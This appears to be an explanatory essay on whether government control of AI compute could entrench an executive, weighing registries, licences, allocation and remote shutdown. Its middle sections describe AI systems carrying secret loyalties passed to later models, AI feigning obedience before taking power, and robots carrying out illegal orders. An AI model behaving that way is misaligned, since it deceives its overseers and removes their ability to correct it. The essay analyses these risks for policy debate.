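# Government control of AI compute as a route to executive entrenchment

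## What compute control is and what entrenchment means

Modern AI systems run on specialised chips. Companies install thousands of these chips in data centres and link them so that they can work on one job. A group of chips linked this way is called a cluster, and the computing power it supplies is called compute. Developers need compute to train a model and then to run copies of it for users. Frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, need the most. Governments already subsidise chip factories, restrict chip exports to rivals and buy computing time for researchers.

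Executive entrenchment is a much older subject than compute control. The executive means the head of government and the ministries, agencies and forces under that person's direction. Entrenchment means changes that make those in power much harder to remove or restrain by lawful means. The worry is that a president, prime minister or ruling party with the power to decide who gets compute could reserve the best AI for their own use, and then use it to avoid being removed or restrained by elections, courts and legislatures. Assessing that worry requires knowing what officials could actually do with chips and what would count as entrenchment.

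### Why governments can get hold of compute

AI has three main technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) concludes that compute is the easiest of the three for a government to control, because of four properties.

Compute is detectable in large clusters, but much less so as individual chips. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, in buildings that can cover several football fields and draw more than 100 megawatts of power. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of that size existed in 2023. The owners need building permits and a grid connection, so officials learn of the project early. The industry has since grown, which has made it more conspicuous. *Map shows where permitting bill could spur new data centers* (Gibbs, 2026) reports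 a count by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory of 32.2 gigawatts of proposed data-centre capacity in Pennsylvania alone, against 1.5 gigawatts already running. But a satellite photograph of a data centre reveals little about the work going on inside, and a single chip is small enough to smuggle. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American advocacy group, estimates that 140,000 advanced chips were diverted to China in 2024.

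Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by disconnecting it from the network. And it is rivalrous, meaning that while a chip is running one person's job, it can't run anyone else's. Rivalry is probably the property that matters most for entrenchment, because when chips are scarce, an official who gives compute to a friend also takes it from somebody else. Published algorithms have neither property, since anybody can copy them for free. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

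Compute can also be measured. Officials can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second, so a law can set a numerical threshold for compute, which is hard to imagine for a research team's talent. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) gives two examples. A 2023 US executive order, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025, set reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act places extra requirements on models trained with more than 10²⁵.

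Last, the supply chain is highly concentrated. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, made over 90 percent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Nvidia designed over 90 percent of data-centre graphics processors, according to figures from 2021 to 2023 used by Sastry and colleagues. They name Amazon, Microsoft and Google as the main owners of the data centres outside China that can train large models. A government with legal authority over one of these firms needs to pressure very few people. Most governments lack that authority and can control only the chips already on their soil.

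Sastry and several co-authors worked at OpenAI when the paper came out. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the paper for general readers, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues call the resulting suspicion of bias "healthy". That suspicion applies more to the paper's recommendations than to the four properties, which outsiders can check.

### Four levers and what an official does with each

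Sastry and colleagues identify three functions of compute control. Visibility means knowing who develops and uses advanced AI, allocation means changing who has the means to do so, and enforcement means preventing or responding to violations of the rules. The practical measures that serve these functions give officials very different amounts of power. Suppose, for example, that a company wants to put 100,000 AI chips into a new building in Pennsylvania.

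A chip registry is an official record of who holds which AI chips and where. The manufacturer gives each chip an identifier and reports its sale, and every later owner reports any resale. If the registry shows that a company holds 100,000 chips of a certain model at a certain address, the official can calculate their total computing power and send an inspector to check that the chips are there. The official's only decision is whom to investigate. The registry provides only visibility, which is incomplete because the registry does not record what the company computes. To learn that, the official would need further reports, for instance from cloud providers about their largest customers.

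Congress has been considering a narrower measure, the Chip Security Act, which would require checks on the location of advanced chips sent abroad, through inspections, company attestations or signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The chip industry's trade association called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says people at Nvidia told him privately that the company could track its chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, reads the bill as leaving the choice of method to the Commerce Department, and in November 2026 legislators were still negotiating it as part of the annual defence bill. Domestic proposals are milder still. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán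 Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes a bill that would require AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report their environmental footprint to the Environmental Protection Agency every year. These reports would produce a list of large sites but not of chips.

Under a cluster licence, a company needs government permission to build or operate a cluster above a set size. It files an application giving the cluster's size, location, owner and purpose. An official grants the licence, refuses it or attaches conditions, and can revoke it later. The closest proposal from Sastry and colleagues is conditional access, in which cloud providers withhold large amounts of compute until a developer meets certain conditions, such as handing over the results of a safety audit, and cut the developer off if it seems to have broken the rules. They want regulators to set the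 conditions because cloud firms earn money by granting access.

That may well be right about the firms, but it moves the decision into the state, where much depends on discretion, meaning an official's freedom to decide a case without a rule that fixes the answer. Under a cluster licensing statute, the official has little to decide if every applicant who passes a published audit gets a licence, but almost everything to decide if the test is whether the cluster serves the national interest. Revoking a licence to punish a breach is enforcement, while refusing one to keep a newcomer out of the market is allocation, whatever the official calls it.

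State allocation means that a government decides who may use how much compute, through ownership, rationing, priority orders or subsidy. A mild example is a ministry giving university researchers free time on a public supercomputer. Sastry and colleagues discuss a strong form, a "compute reserve", in which one or more governments would buy most or all of the newest chips at market prices and then resell them or rent them out. In one of their illustrations, the reserve's managers review the evidence every six months, decide that AI is moving a little too fast, and fill only half of each order. A Pennsylvania company that ordered 100,000 chips would get 50,000. The managers could rent out the remaining chips for projects they considered less risky, and they would choose who could rent them.

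Sastry and colleagues contrast this with an annual quota on chip production, which would raise prices and slow everyone down but give the government hardly any new ability to choose who gets chips. They accept that a reserve might give "excessive power" to the individual policymakers who run it.

Remote enforcement applies once a data centre is running. A mechanism built into the chips or the data centre lets an outside party limit or disable them from a distance. In the version Sastry and colleagues sketch, a small co-processor on each chip holds a signed digital certificate. The regulator renews the certificate periodically, with the chipmaker handling the mechanics, and if it lapses, the chip slows down or stops. An official decides which certificates to renew as they come due. This power is unusual because the official can shut a company down by letting its certificates lapse, without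 sending inspectors or needing help from the company's staff.

These mechanisms are some way from working, and the paper calls them "highly speculative". Location checks don't require them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the checks can operate "without kill switches, backdoors, or hardware changes". The group supports the Chip Security Act and so has reason to say this, but the distinction is sound. A legislature can let an agency know where chips are without letting it turn them off. However, an official who wants to refuse, ration or disable compute selectively first has to know who has it, and a registry is the obvious place to look.

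### What counts as entrenchment

*Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) defines entrenchment, at its most general, as making political change harder than it otherwise would or should be. Long tenure alone doesn't qualify. Angela Merkel won four elections and led Germany for sixteen years, with the attention and name recognition that come with being chancellor, but reasonable observers don't call that entrenchment.

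Levinson and Sachs offer two tests for distinguishing entrenchment from ordinary incumbency advantage. The first is whether a present majority can get its way. The second is whether an arrangement has become harder to undo than it was to create. Under the second test, an unpopular incumbent who cannot be dislodged is not entrenched if she once beat a predecessor with the same advantages. This test suits compute rather well. If a government writes better policy because its ministries have excellent AI, and the opposition inherits that AI after winning, the government has only an incumbency advantage. If the government uses its control of compute to stop the opposition from winning, or from governing afterwards, it has added an advantage that its predecessor never had.

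Levinson and Sachs also distinguish formal entrenchment, which works through the rules of elections and lawmaking, from functional entrenchment, which works through ordinary policy. In 2011, for example, Wisconsin's Republican legislature sharply curtailed collective bargaining by public-sector unions, which tend to organise and raise money for Democrats, but exempted the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor. The legislature did not have to change any election rules to do this. Levinson and Sachs argue that courts and scholars scrutinise formal entrenchment but mostly ignore functional entrenchment. Entrenchment through compute would usually be functional, since a licensing decision about a data centre looks like ordinary industrial policy and often will be.

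The political scientist Nancy Bermeo supplies the vocabulary for how democracies weaken. Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, distinguishes six routes. Three had become rarer since the Cold War:

- the open-ended coup, in which soldiers or other state elites oust the executive and promise nothing;
- the executive coup, or self-coup;
- blatant fraud on election day.

The other three had persisted or grown:

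- the "promissory" coup, whose leaders pledge early elections;
- the manipulation of elections long before polling day;
- executive aggrandizement.

Executive aggrandizement occurs when an elected leader gradually weakens checks on executive power, one institution at a time and through legal channels. Nancy Bermeo's main example is Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. A 2010 referendum gave the president the power to name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law then increased the justice minister's control over the judiciary, and within six months more than three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts.

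In a self-coup, the leader also came to office lawfully but seizes further power unlawfully, usually in one sweep, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. Bermeo counts five self-coups in the 1990s but only one in a democracy, in Niger, between 2000 and 2013, when her count ends. A military coup differs from both because it removes the executive, as when officers overthrew Mali's government in March 2012. The coup leaders may entrench themselves later.

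Entrenchment is the condition that results when aggrandizement or a self-coup succeeds, which doesn't always happen. At the end of 2015, Bermeo was encouraged by Ecuador, where President Rafael Correa had promised not to run again in 2017, and by Venezuela, where the opposition had just won a supermajority in the legislature. Correa did step down, but Venezuela's government stripped the new legislature of its powers within two years. Ordinary incumbency and entrenched rule can reasonably be pictured as two ends of a scale, with aggrandizement covering the long stretch between them and a self-coup as an attempt to jump straight to entrenched rule.

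### When the ruling party also holds the legislature

If an executive controls only the ministries and abuses a cluster licence, a hostile legislature can hold hearings, cut the licensing office's budget or repeal the law. If the ruling party also has a legislative majority, it can lawfully rewrite the statute to replace the published audit with a national-interest test. A large enough majority can even amend the constitution. Bermeo reports that Correa's party in Ecuador won 73 percent of the seats in 2013 under a constitution that a two-thirds vote could amend, and in December 2015 the legislature voted to abolish presidential term limits. Haggard and Kaufman's *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (2021) draws on sixteen cases and lists rulers' control of the legislature as one of three causes of backsliding, alongside polarisation and the way small, successive abuses divide and disorient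 the opposition.

The American legal scholars Levinson and Richard Pildes have made a more general version of the point. The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) summarises their thesis as the claim that restraint on government comes from the rival parties. NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves* recounts their attack on the textbook view that the branches of government restrain one another. If they are right, a duty to report compute decisions to Congress protects very little while the president's party controls Congress.

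The legal scholar Elinson thinks this is too simple. After studying the impeachments of Bill Clinton and Donald Trump and several large reform laws, Elinson argues that disagreement inside the ruling party is central, not just whether one party holds both branches. The two views are more compatible than this suggests, since a majority makes abuse easier, but less so when it is divided. Divisions within the ruling party matter more in parliamentary countries, where a prime minister normally commands the legislature from the first day and rebels in the governing party may be the only legislators able to stop an abuse.

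Sastry and colleagues, who set out most of these levers, also warn that compute governance can "entrench authoritarian regimes", and they propose guardrails against it. People therefore agree on the danger, at least in the abstract. But compute control includes both a registry kept by an independent agency and an off-switch in the president's office, and people disagree about which levers, held by whom, would move a country along the scale from ordinary incumbency towards entrenched rule.

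## The case that control of compute would entrench an executive

Critics of compute control seldom lay out their whole argument in one place. Assembled from several of them, it goes like this:

1. Rulers have always needed the cooperation of many people.
2. Capable, obedient AI reduces that need.
3. The supply of AI labour grows with compute.
4. Whoever licenses or allocates compute therefore decides who has AI labour.
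5. An executive with discretion over those decisions can favour allies and starve rivals.

If all five claims hold, a law that lets officials decide who gets compute also lets them decide who gets the means of staying in power. The claims about rulers and AI labour come mostly from Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who want governments to oversee AI companies more closely. The claims about licensing come mostly from opponents of regulation. Few of the people quoted below would accept all five claims, but the claims fit together well enough to take seriously, and each faces a reasonable objection.

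### Rulers need other people

Even a dictator depends on soldiers to obey orders, officials to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy going. Forethought argues that this dependence spreads power through society, because people who carry out orders can work slowly, refuse or tell a journalist.

Davidson explained how coups work in an August 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. On Singh's account, most officers want to end up on the winning side and would hate to shoot their colleagues, so a plotter has to make every officer believe that the others have already gone along with the coup. The plotter might seize the radio station and announce victory, or call the top commanders to a meeting and declare that everyone present has agreed. If nobody objects, each commander takes the others' silence for support.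 Davidson thinks a tenth of the army could win this way, even if most of the other soldiers preferred the old government.

Force and organisation aren't enough, because the rest of society also has to acquiesce. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular it handed power back. An elected president who wants to escape restraint starts with more legitimacy than a general, but also needs many helpers and has to give them a justification they can repeat in public.

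AI may matter less for how a ruler takes power than for entrenchment, or how hard the ruler is to remove afterwards. People seeking power have often found the human help they needed. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and leaders in Venezuela and Hungary weakened the checks on their power with human helpers alone. Davidson accepts that mature democracies have resisted generals far better than they have resisted presidents. If loyal humans are that easy to find, an executive gains less by replacing them with AI. But human helpers can change their minds later, and a ruler who has replaced even close allies with AI no longer has to worry about that.

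### Obedient AI could replace them

Forethought names three risk factors that very capable AI would introduce:

- singular loyalty, where an institution's AI workforce openly obeys one leader or a small group;
- secret loyalties, where AI systems appear to serve an institution but covertly work for somebody else, as a human spy would;
- exclusive access, where only a few people can use the most capable AI systems.

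AI systems could become loyal to a single leader without anyone plotting it. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the armed forces buy robots to replace soldiers as tensions with a foreign rival rise. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. Their hurried developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority. Nobody notices the omission until the head of state gives an illegal order and the robots carry it out. American soldiers would probably refuse such an order. Davidson notes that they are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be, and that Donald Trump had friction with the military over using it against protests.

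Control of AI compute could also entrench a leader through civilian government, which wouldn't require robots. Governments often have legal powers that they barely use because they lack the staff. Cheap AI labour would let a leader enforce every minor rule against opponents and watch many more people. If civil servants resigned in protest or workers went on strike, AI could do their jobs. In oil states, governments that live off resource revenue tend to become less accountable to taxpayers. Similarly, a government that could live off taxes on AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens prosperous.

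Secret loyalties are mainly a worry about company bosses. A chief executive who had replaced the engineers with obedient AI could tell it to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems, which would pass it on to later generations until the armed forces bought the result. A president has less need for hidden loyalties. As Davidson told AXRP, a president can openly claim that government AI ought to obey the head of government, and so can't really get caught. But a president would have to intervene heavily to get exclusive access to an AI system, which the company that builds it has by default, and control of compute would be one way to do so.

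All of this depends on AI good enough to do the work, and in April 2025 Forethought said all three factors required AI far more capable than anything then available. AI has improved a lot since then. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh predicts that within 20 years AI will make up 99 percent of the workforce in the military, the government and the private sector, though that number is a guess. Davidson expects AI to become good at political strategy later than at coding or mathematics, where a computer can check the answer at once.

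A better objection is that people would still have to build the AI and make it obedient, and they could refuse. Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, refused to drop its limits on the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, which Dwarkesh calls a warning shot. So the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs might fall from millions to a few hundred engineers and executives, but not to zero. However, a few hundred people are much easier to bully than a few million, and an official who controls their chips could threaten to withhold them.

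### Why aligned AI doesn't remove the risk

Forethought argues that the risk of a coup exists whether or not AI systems are aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals people intend. Much AI safety research aims at alignment, but on this view its success would not be enough to prevent coups.

If alignment works, developers can align an AI system to one person as well as they can to the good of society, and an AI workforce that reliably does what one person wants is what someone plotting a coup needs. If alignment fails and nobody notices, a leader could seize power using AI that is only pretending to obey. The coup may succeed for a while, until the AI systems take power themselves. Only visible failure offers some protection, because few people would stake a coup on AI systems that obviously can't be trusted.

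Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, said that the technology that would make a robot army loyal is alignment. Davidson replied that solving alignment wouldn't make a coup much more likely, because people usually fear AI that seems aligned but isn't, and a president would hand the army over to that AI too. He made an exception for a world in which everyone knows that alignment is unsolved, where solving it would remove a reason to hesitate.

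### More compute means more AI labour

A trained AI model is a file, so a company can run as many copies of it as its chips can handle, whereas a new human worker takes about twenty years to raise and educate.

Forethought estimates that a single project could run between 1 and 10 billion copies of an AI system by 2030, if AI systems by then need no more computation than a human brain to do the same work. Each copy could work every hour of the year, about five times as many hours as a full-time employee, so the copies would equal 5 to 50 billion human workers. The world's human workforce is more than 3 billion.

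The estimate depends heavily on the comparison with the brain, but the argument can hold even if the estimate is far off. If AI needed a hundred times as much computation as a brain, the same calculation would give 50 to 500 million workers, which is still many times the staff of the US federal government.

A government that controls compute can also keep its advantage when models are freely shared. Forethought warns that a few people could still hold the strongest capabilities if everyone had the model but only they had the compute to get the most out of it. A ministry with a large data centre and an opposition party with a few rented chips might run the same open-weight model, which anybody can download, but the ministry would have far more AI labour.

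AI progress depends on better methods as well as chips, however. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a model of a given quality about threefold a year, and improvements made after the main training run add perhaps another factor of three, on an informal estimate from Anthropic. Together, these multiply to roughly 40-fold a year, of which chips contribute only a factor of 4.5. Methods can spread even when a government controls the chips, so a rival with better methods can get more AI labour out of less compute.

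This is a good objection to the claim that chips determine everything, but a weaker one to the claim that they determine who is ahead at a given moment. If all the companies know roughly the same techniques, as they do when researchers publish or change jobs, then each company's share of the AI labour is roughly its share of the compute. And if AI itself starts to do the research, the project that can run the most AI researchers will probably find the next technique too.

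### Whoever hands out compute hands out labour

If AI labour depends on compute, a permit to build a cluster is also a permit to take on a workforce. Some people want strict control of the world's compute to slow AI down. The blogger thedavidsj argues in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* that whoever ran such a regime would have great power, partly because the controls would have to be severe and partly because compute is so important.

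The writer thedavidsj, who advised the US government on chip export controls and still thinks some of them are justified, disputes the popular comparison between AI chips and uranium. Uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can monitor a power station without monitoring everyone who uses its electricity. AI chips have countless uses, most of them legitimate. After months of looking for a technical way to identify the dangerous uses without prying into the others, thedavidsj concluded that there probably isn't one. If that's right, strict compute control would require officials to intrude on people's affairs much more than nuclear inspection ever did.

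No US official has this power over AI models yet. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that no agency has the authority to license them. Under recent Supreme Court doctrine, agencies need clear permission from Congress for major decisions, and judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Congress would therefore have to pass a law granting that authority. Even then, a company already entitled to its licence could invoke the constitutional right to due process if the government tried to revoke it.

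These are real barriers to abuse under today's law, but the argument is about laws Congress might pass next. The same paper advises Congress to exempt model licensing from two procedures so that the rules can keep pace with AI. One is review by a White House office, though dropping it might loosen the president's control over the licensing agency. The other is the public comment period for new rules. Without it, a company might learn of changes to its licence criteria only after they were made.

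Another, more practical objection is that a company with a licence usually sells AI to anyone who pays, including the government's opponents. An executive who decides who owns the chips therefore doesn't necessarily decide who gets the AI's labour. To cut off an opposition party, the executive would have to pressure every seller or ensure that there were very few.

### How each lever could be abused

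Suppose the Pennsylvania company with 100,000 chips rents AI to the opposition's election campaign, and the president's staff wants it to stop.

An executive's staff can use a chip registry to see how much a company has to lose and where its chips are. If cloud providers must also report their biggest customers, the staff can see which companies depend on which providers. The registry can't hurt a company directly, but the staff could use this information to target it with tax and building inspections.

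A licence to run a computing cluster is most useful to an executive's staff as a threat. They can put pressure on a company without revoking its licence, by asking for more documents before the next renewal, setting no deadline, and leaving the company to work out why. Delay is expensive for the company because its chips lose value as newer ones come out, and it is difficult to challenge in court because nobody has refused the renewal yet.

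State allocation of compute works as patronage. In the compute reserve that Sastry and colleagues describe, managers might favour firms whose owners support the president, or universities in districts that the ruling party needs to win. Recipients of cheap compute would then have a reason to keep the government in office, much as Wisconsin's exempted unions had a reason to be glad they had endorsed the governor.

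Remote enforcement would let the government stop a company's chips before a court could intervene. A company that loses a licence can ask a judge to suspend the decision while its chips keep running. But if the certificates its chips need to run lapse in the last week of a campaign, the chips stop immediately and the company doesn't get a hearing until after the vote. The regulator can also blame the lapse on a technical fault.

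None of this has to happen often. Imagine another company whose licence is up for renewal in March. In January a newspaper asks to use its models to go through a minister's financial records. The company's lawyers suggest that the timing is bad, and it turns the newspaper down. No official has threatened the company, and perhaps none knows about the request. There is nothing to sue over and nothing for a legislative committee to investigate. One public example could be enough to make companies this cautious, and in 2026 they had both the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic and an export-control order against the same firm to consider.

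Having only a few licence-holders would make this worse. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* argues that when most people use models from a few developers, those developers end up setting the limits of acceptable speech. If five nervous companies train their chatbots to avoid discussing the minister's finances, millions of users get the same evasive answer.

The effect may not be large, though. Self-censorship leaves little evidence, so it is easy to overestimate how common it is, and Anthropic kept its limits in place despite being punished for them.

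### A worked example

Licensing decisions can add up quickly. In a hypothetical country with 100 units of compute, the government holds 10, a friendly firm holds 20, and five independent firms hold 14 each. The government and the friendly firm together hold 30 units, a little over twice as much as any independent firm.

The licensing office now revokes the licences of two independent firms on grounds of national security. The firms keep their chips but can no longer run them, so they have to sell. Any buyer needs a licence for a bigger cluster, and the office grants one only to the friendly firm. The governing bloc now has 58 units, while its largest rival still has 14. The bloc used to have about twice as much compute as that rival and now has about four times as much. Its share of the country's compute has grown from a minority to a majority.

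The damage depends almost entirely on who gets the 28 units:

| What happens to the two firms' 28 units | Governing bloc | Largest rival | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firms keep them | 30 | 14 | 2.1 to 1 |
| The friendly firm buys them | 58 | 14 | 4.1 to 1 |
| They stand idle | 30 | 14 | 2.1 to 1 |
| The other three independents split them | 30 | 23.3 | 1.3 to 1 |

Control of compute becomes dangerous when the government can both revoke one firm's licence and choose which other firm may expand. An ordinary licensing law would probably give both powers to the same office. Revocation alone does not extend the government's lead over its largest rival, and would shrink that lead if the other independents could buy the released chips without restriction.

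A 4 to 1 lead in chips puts a rival at a serious but not hopeless disadvantage. At the threefold yearly improvement in training algorithms given above, the rival could train an equally good model on a quarter of the chips if its methods were about sixteen months ahead. Before the revocations, it would have needed to be only eight months ahead.

The example also assumes that the friendly firm does what the government wants. After the purchase, that firm holds 48 units of compute and the government holds 10. An executive who builds up a firm in this way may find that it has its own plans. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* describes the lobbying for AI licences as regulatory capture, in which an industry bends its regulator to its own interests. On that view, the favours are just as likely to serve the company as the president. The government could still threaten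 to revoke the firm's licence. It is hard to say whether that threat outweighs 48 units of compute, and the answer probably differs from country to country.

### The libertarian version

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has a similar fear that does not depend on robot soldiers. As a default, Thierer favors "permissionless innovation", a general freedom to develop new technology without asking a regulator first. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer (2023) asks whether efforts to deal with global AI risks could create even bigger ones. A later blog post by Thierer argues that some policymakers are about to swap a hypothetical danger, powerful AI, for a "very real existential risk", authoritarian government control over computation and science.

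One reason is surveillance. Software is easy to copy and move, so to stop all unlicensed training, officials would have to watch an enormous number of computers. Thierer called this monitoring "Orwellian", according to TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*. Another is favouritism. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026), Thierer attacked proposals for the government to own shares in AI companies. Officials would have to decide which firms deserve support and which technical approaches to develop. Thierer calls the result "state corporatism", whether the left or the right proposes it.

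Unlike the five-step argument, this version doesn't rely on AI replacing anybody. A government that decides who may compute already has power over research and speech, however good or bad AI turns out to be. But the argument treats a registry of chips, a half share in OpenAI and global surveillance of computers as steps in a single progression, though they are very different measures, and Thierer doesn't show that a country that takes the first step can't stop. It also seems a little unfair to call one danger hypothetical and the other very real when neither has happened yet. Thierer does accept precautionary rules for some uses of AI, such as pervasive automated policing with facial recognition, and these would at least restrain an executive in an area that matters.

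### The open-source version

Howard (2023) argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that a powerful AI model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, and that nobody can guarantee such a tool will never do harm. A regulator who insists on safety will therefore end up keeping the full model from the public, who will get only a restricted service. The few people with full access will be far more powerful than everyone else.

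Everybody who cares about power will then try to join the few who control the models. Some will steal the models, which are only numbers in a file. Others will seek jobs in the companies that hold them, or in "the government departments that make these decisions". Licensing makes this worse because it gives an unelected board the final say over who may build the most powerful technology in the world. Howard thinks such a board could become the most powerful group on the planet. The proposed alternative is to let everyone have the models, regulate what people do with AI, and require them to disclose when they connect it to sensitive infrastructure.

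Howard mostly expects companies to gain the most, with governments among the losers. But the point about ambitious people also applies to an executive. A licensing office this important will attract exactly the people who shouldn't run it, and a president who appoints its head can choose one of them directly.

Howard also says that limits on compute are impossible to enforce, because volunteers can link ordinary gaming computers over the internet and train a model together. This conflicts with the rest of the case, because compute can't make anybody the most powerful group in the world if it can't be controlled. Howard's answer is that the limits could work if governments policed every personal computer, which would be a catastrophe of its own. So limits that people can evade would threaten democracy less than critics fear, and preventing all evasion would require the state to watch everyone.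 Between these extremes, a government could ignore hobbyists and control only the largest clusters, which would still let it decide who could compete at the top.

In 2023 Howard put the price of joining the leaders at around $100 million, which thousands of companies could have paid. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost more than $1 billion by the start of 2027. Higher costs weaken the claim that outsiders can always build their own models, and strengthen the warning about concentration.

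Forethought shares much of this worry but stops short of Howard's remedy. It wants companies to share AI that is good at strategy as widely as possible, so that nobody has a monopoly on good political advice. But it doesn't want them to share AI that can design weapons, which it would rather have several government bodies supervise.

### From a lead in compute to lasting power

A coup needs force, organisation and acquiescence, and a 4 to 1 lead in compute provides none of these directly. Asked on AXRP whether exclusive access to the best AI would be enough on its own, Davidson said it was "a lot less clear" than the case of a loyal robot army. The leader's most obvious move would be to ask the AI how to get loyal systems into the armed forces. If that failed, the leader might use the AI to design new weapons and build them in automated factories, but this depends on what Davidson calls the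 more science-fictional claims about superintelligence.

Loyal military AI, by contrast, could be enough without any lead in compute. A president who persuades the armed forces to buy robots that obey the commander-in-chief would gain force through ordinary procurement, and may never need a cluster licence. This is probably the most serious difficulty for the argument, because the most direct way to use AI for a coup is through the defence ministry, and that would remain possible even if a country refused every kind of compute control.

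An executive can also become entrenched without a coup, and compute matters more in that case. In another scenario from Forethought, a head of state moves all frontier AI development into one government agency and gets sole use of its best systems. The ruling party then wins landslides with carefully tuned messages, sues its opponents selectively and stages a cyberattack to justify emergency powers. Most of this happens before the leader needs any soldiers, and by the time the leader dissolves the legislature, few people are left who could object.

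AI is already good at persuasion. Davidson recalled a study in which AI posted on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and scored close to the top one percent of commenters. It is less certain how much a larger quantity of AI would add. An opposition with 14 units of compute also has excellent speechwriters and lawyers, and a government with 58 units can't make its voters four times as persuaded. Forethought says that a small group would struggle to take over a country if everybody had access to these capabilities, because people could keep each other in check. An executive would therefore gain much more from cutting rivals off altogether than from outbuilding them, and officials who can revoke licences or switch off chips are in a position to do that.

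## The case that compute oversight protects more than it endangers

Most serious supporters of compute oversight agree that a bad government could abuse it. Sastry and colleagues call compute governance a "double-edged sword" and cite Thierer and Howard on the danger of centralised power, but they still recommend a narrow form of it. The nineteen authors disagree about which specific measures, if any, are desirable, and they prescribe none. Their advice is mostly about limits. Governments should leave consumer hardware alone, use compute controls only where penalties after the fact would be inadequate, review the thresholds at least once a year, and add legal safeguards such as judicial review.

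Four arguments support compute oversight. If governments leave compute alone, power will gather in a few companies that nobody elected. Open rules are safer than the ad hoc pressure officials would otherwise apply. Narrow rules would leave most computing untouched. Finally, a registry would show legislators and the public what compute the executive's own agencies hold. This last argument matters most for entrenchment, but a registry of this kind is also furthest from what governments do now.

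### Companies that nobody elected

Compute is already concentrated in private hands. In 2024 Heim and colleagues found that almost every start-up working on advanced AI had made a deal for compute with a big American technology company. Even Mistral, a French company that presented itself as a European champion, had done so. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces this "compute divide" to the same properties that make compute attractive to regulators. A company can meter and withhold compute as easily as a ministry can, so if a country rejects government control of compute, the owners of the data centres still decide who gets it.

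A chip registry would partly address Forethought's worry about company bosses. If one company had, say, 40 percent of the country's AI chips, the registry would reveal it, and a legislature or competition authority could then start asking questions, even though a hidden loyalty inside a model would go undetected. Outsiders can't easily find out how many chips a company has. Sastry and colleagues note that leading developers increasingly keep quiet about how much compute they use, and that cloud companies publish little about the capacity of their largest data centres.

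Private concentration of compute may, however, be less dangerous than government control, partly because companies can't arrest people. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that control over computation was "fairly widely distributed", except in chip production and large data centres. They also thought the owners of those data centres weren't using their position for political ends, but might in future.

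Private concentration is still bad on the critics' own view, because a president can pressure three dominant companies more easily than thirty. But a licensing system could make concentration worse. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that central control over access to compute could help incumbent companies capture their regulator and could suppress academic and open-source research. Disclosure and ordinary competition law would address concentration more directly and give the executive less power to abuse. Concern about private power is therefore a good argument for registries, but not for permits.

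### Open rules and improvised pressure

Governments intervene in compute even when no statute tells them how. The Pentagon punished Anthropic without any law on compute licensing. An analysis from Fudan University describes a less dramatic example from export policy. In March 2026, Bloomberg and other outlets reported that the US Commerce Department was considering a rule that would tie chip export licences to the amount of computing power a company wanted. The department withdrew the proposal before formally issuing it, so companies had to guess at the details of a rule that might have determined their plans.

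Supporters of oversight prefer a published compute threshold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that regulators would ideally go by what an AI system can do, but they often learn this only after a company has trained it. A company can estimate the compute in advance. The threshold also leaves officials little to decide, because they only need to check whether a training run exceeds 10²⁶ operations.

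Penalties can be equally explicit. The law firm King & Spalding describes a 2026 US bill that would fine a company at least $100,000 a day for failing to give the National Security Agency required access to a frontier model. The attorney general would have to give the company notice and seven days to comply before starting enforcement. A company that objected to the rule could still read its terms, budget for the fines and challenge the rule in court.

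The weakness in this argument is that a president who gains a licensing statute keeps the existing powers to cancel contracts, restrict exports and declare emergencies. Open rules would replace improvised pressure only if the statute were the sole way officials could legally restrict a domestic cluster. Sastry and colleagues suggest limiting, by statute where possible, the types of control, the information regulators may demand and the companies covered. Without an exclusivity clause as well, companies could still face both the rules and the pressure.

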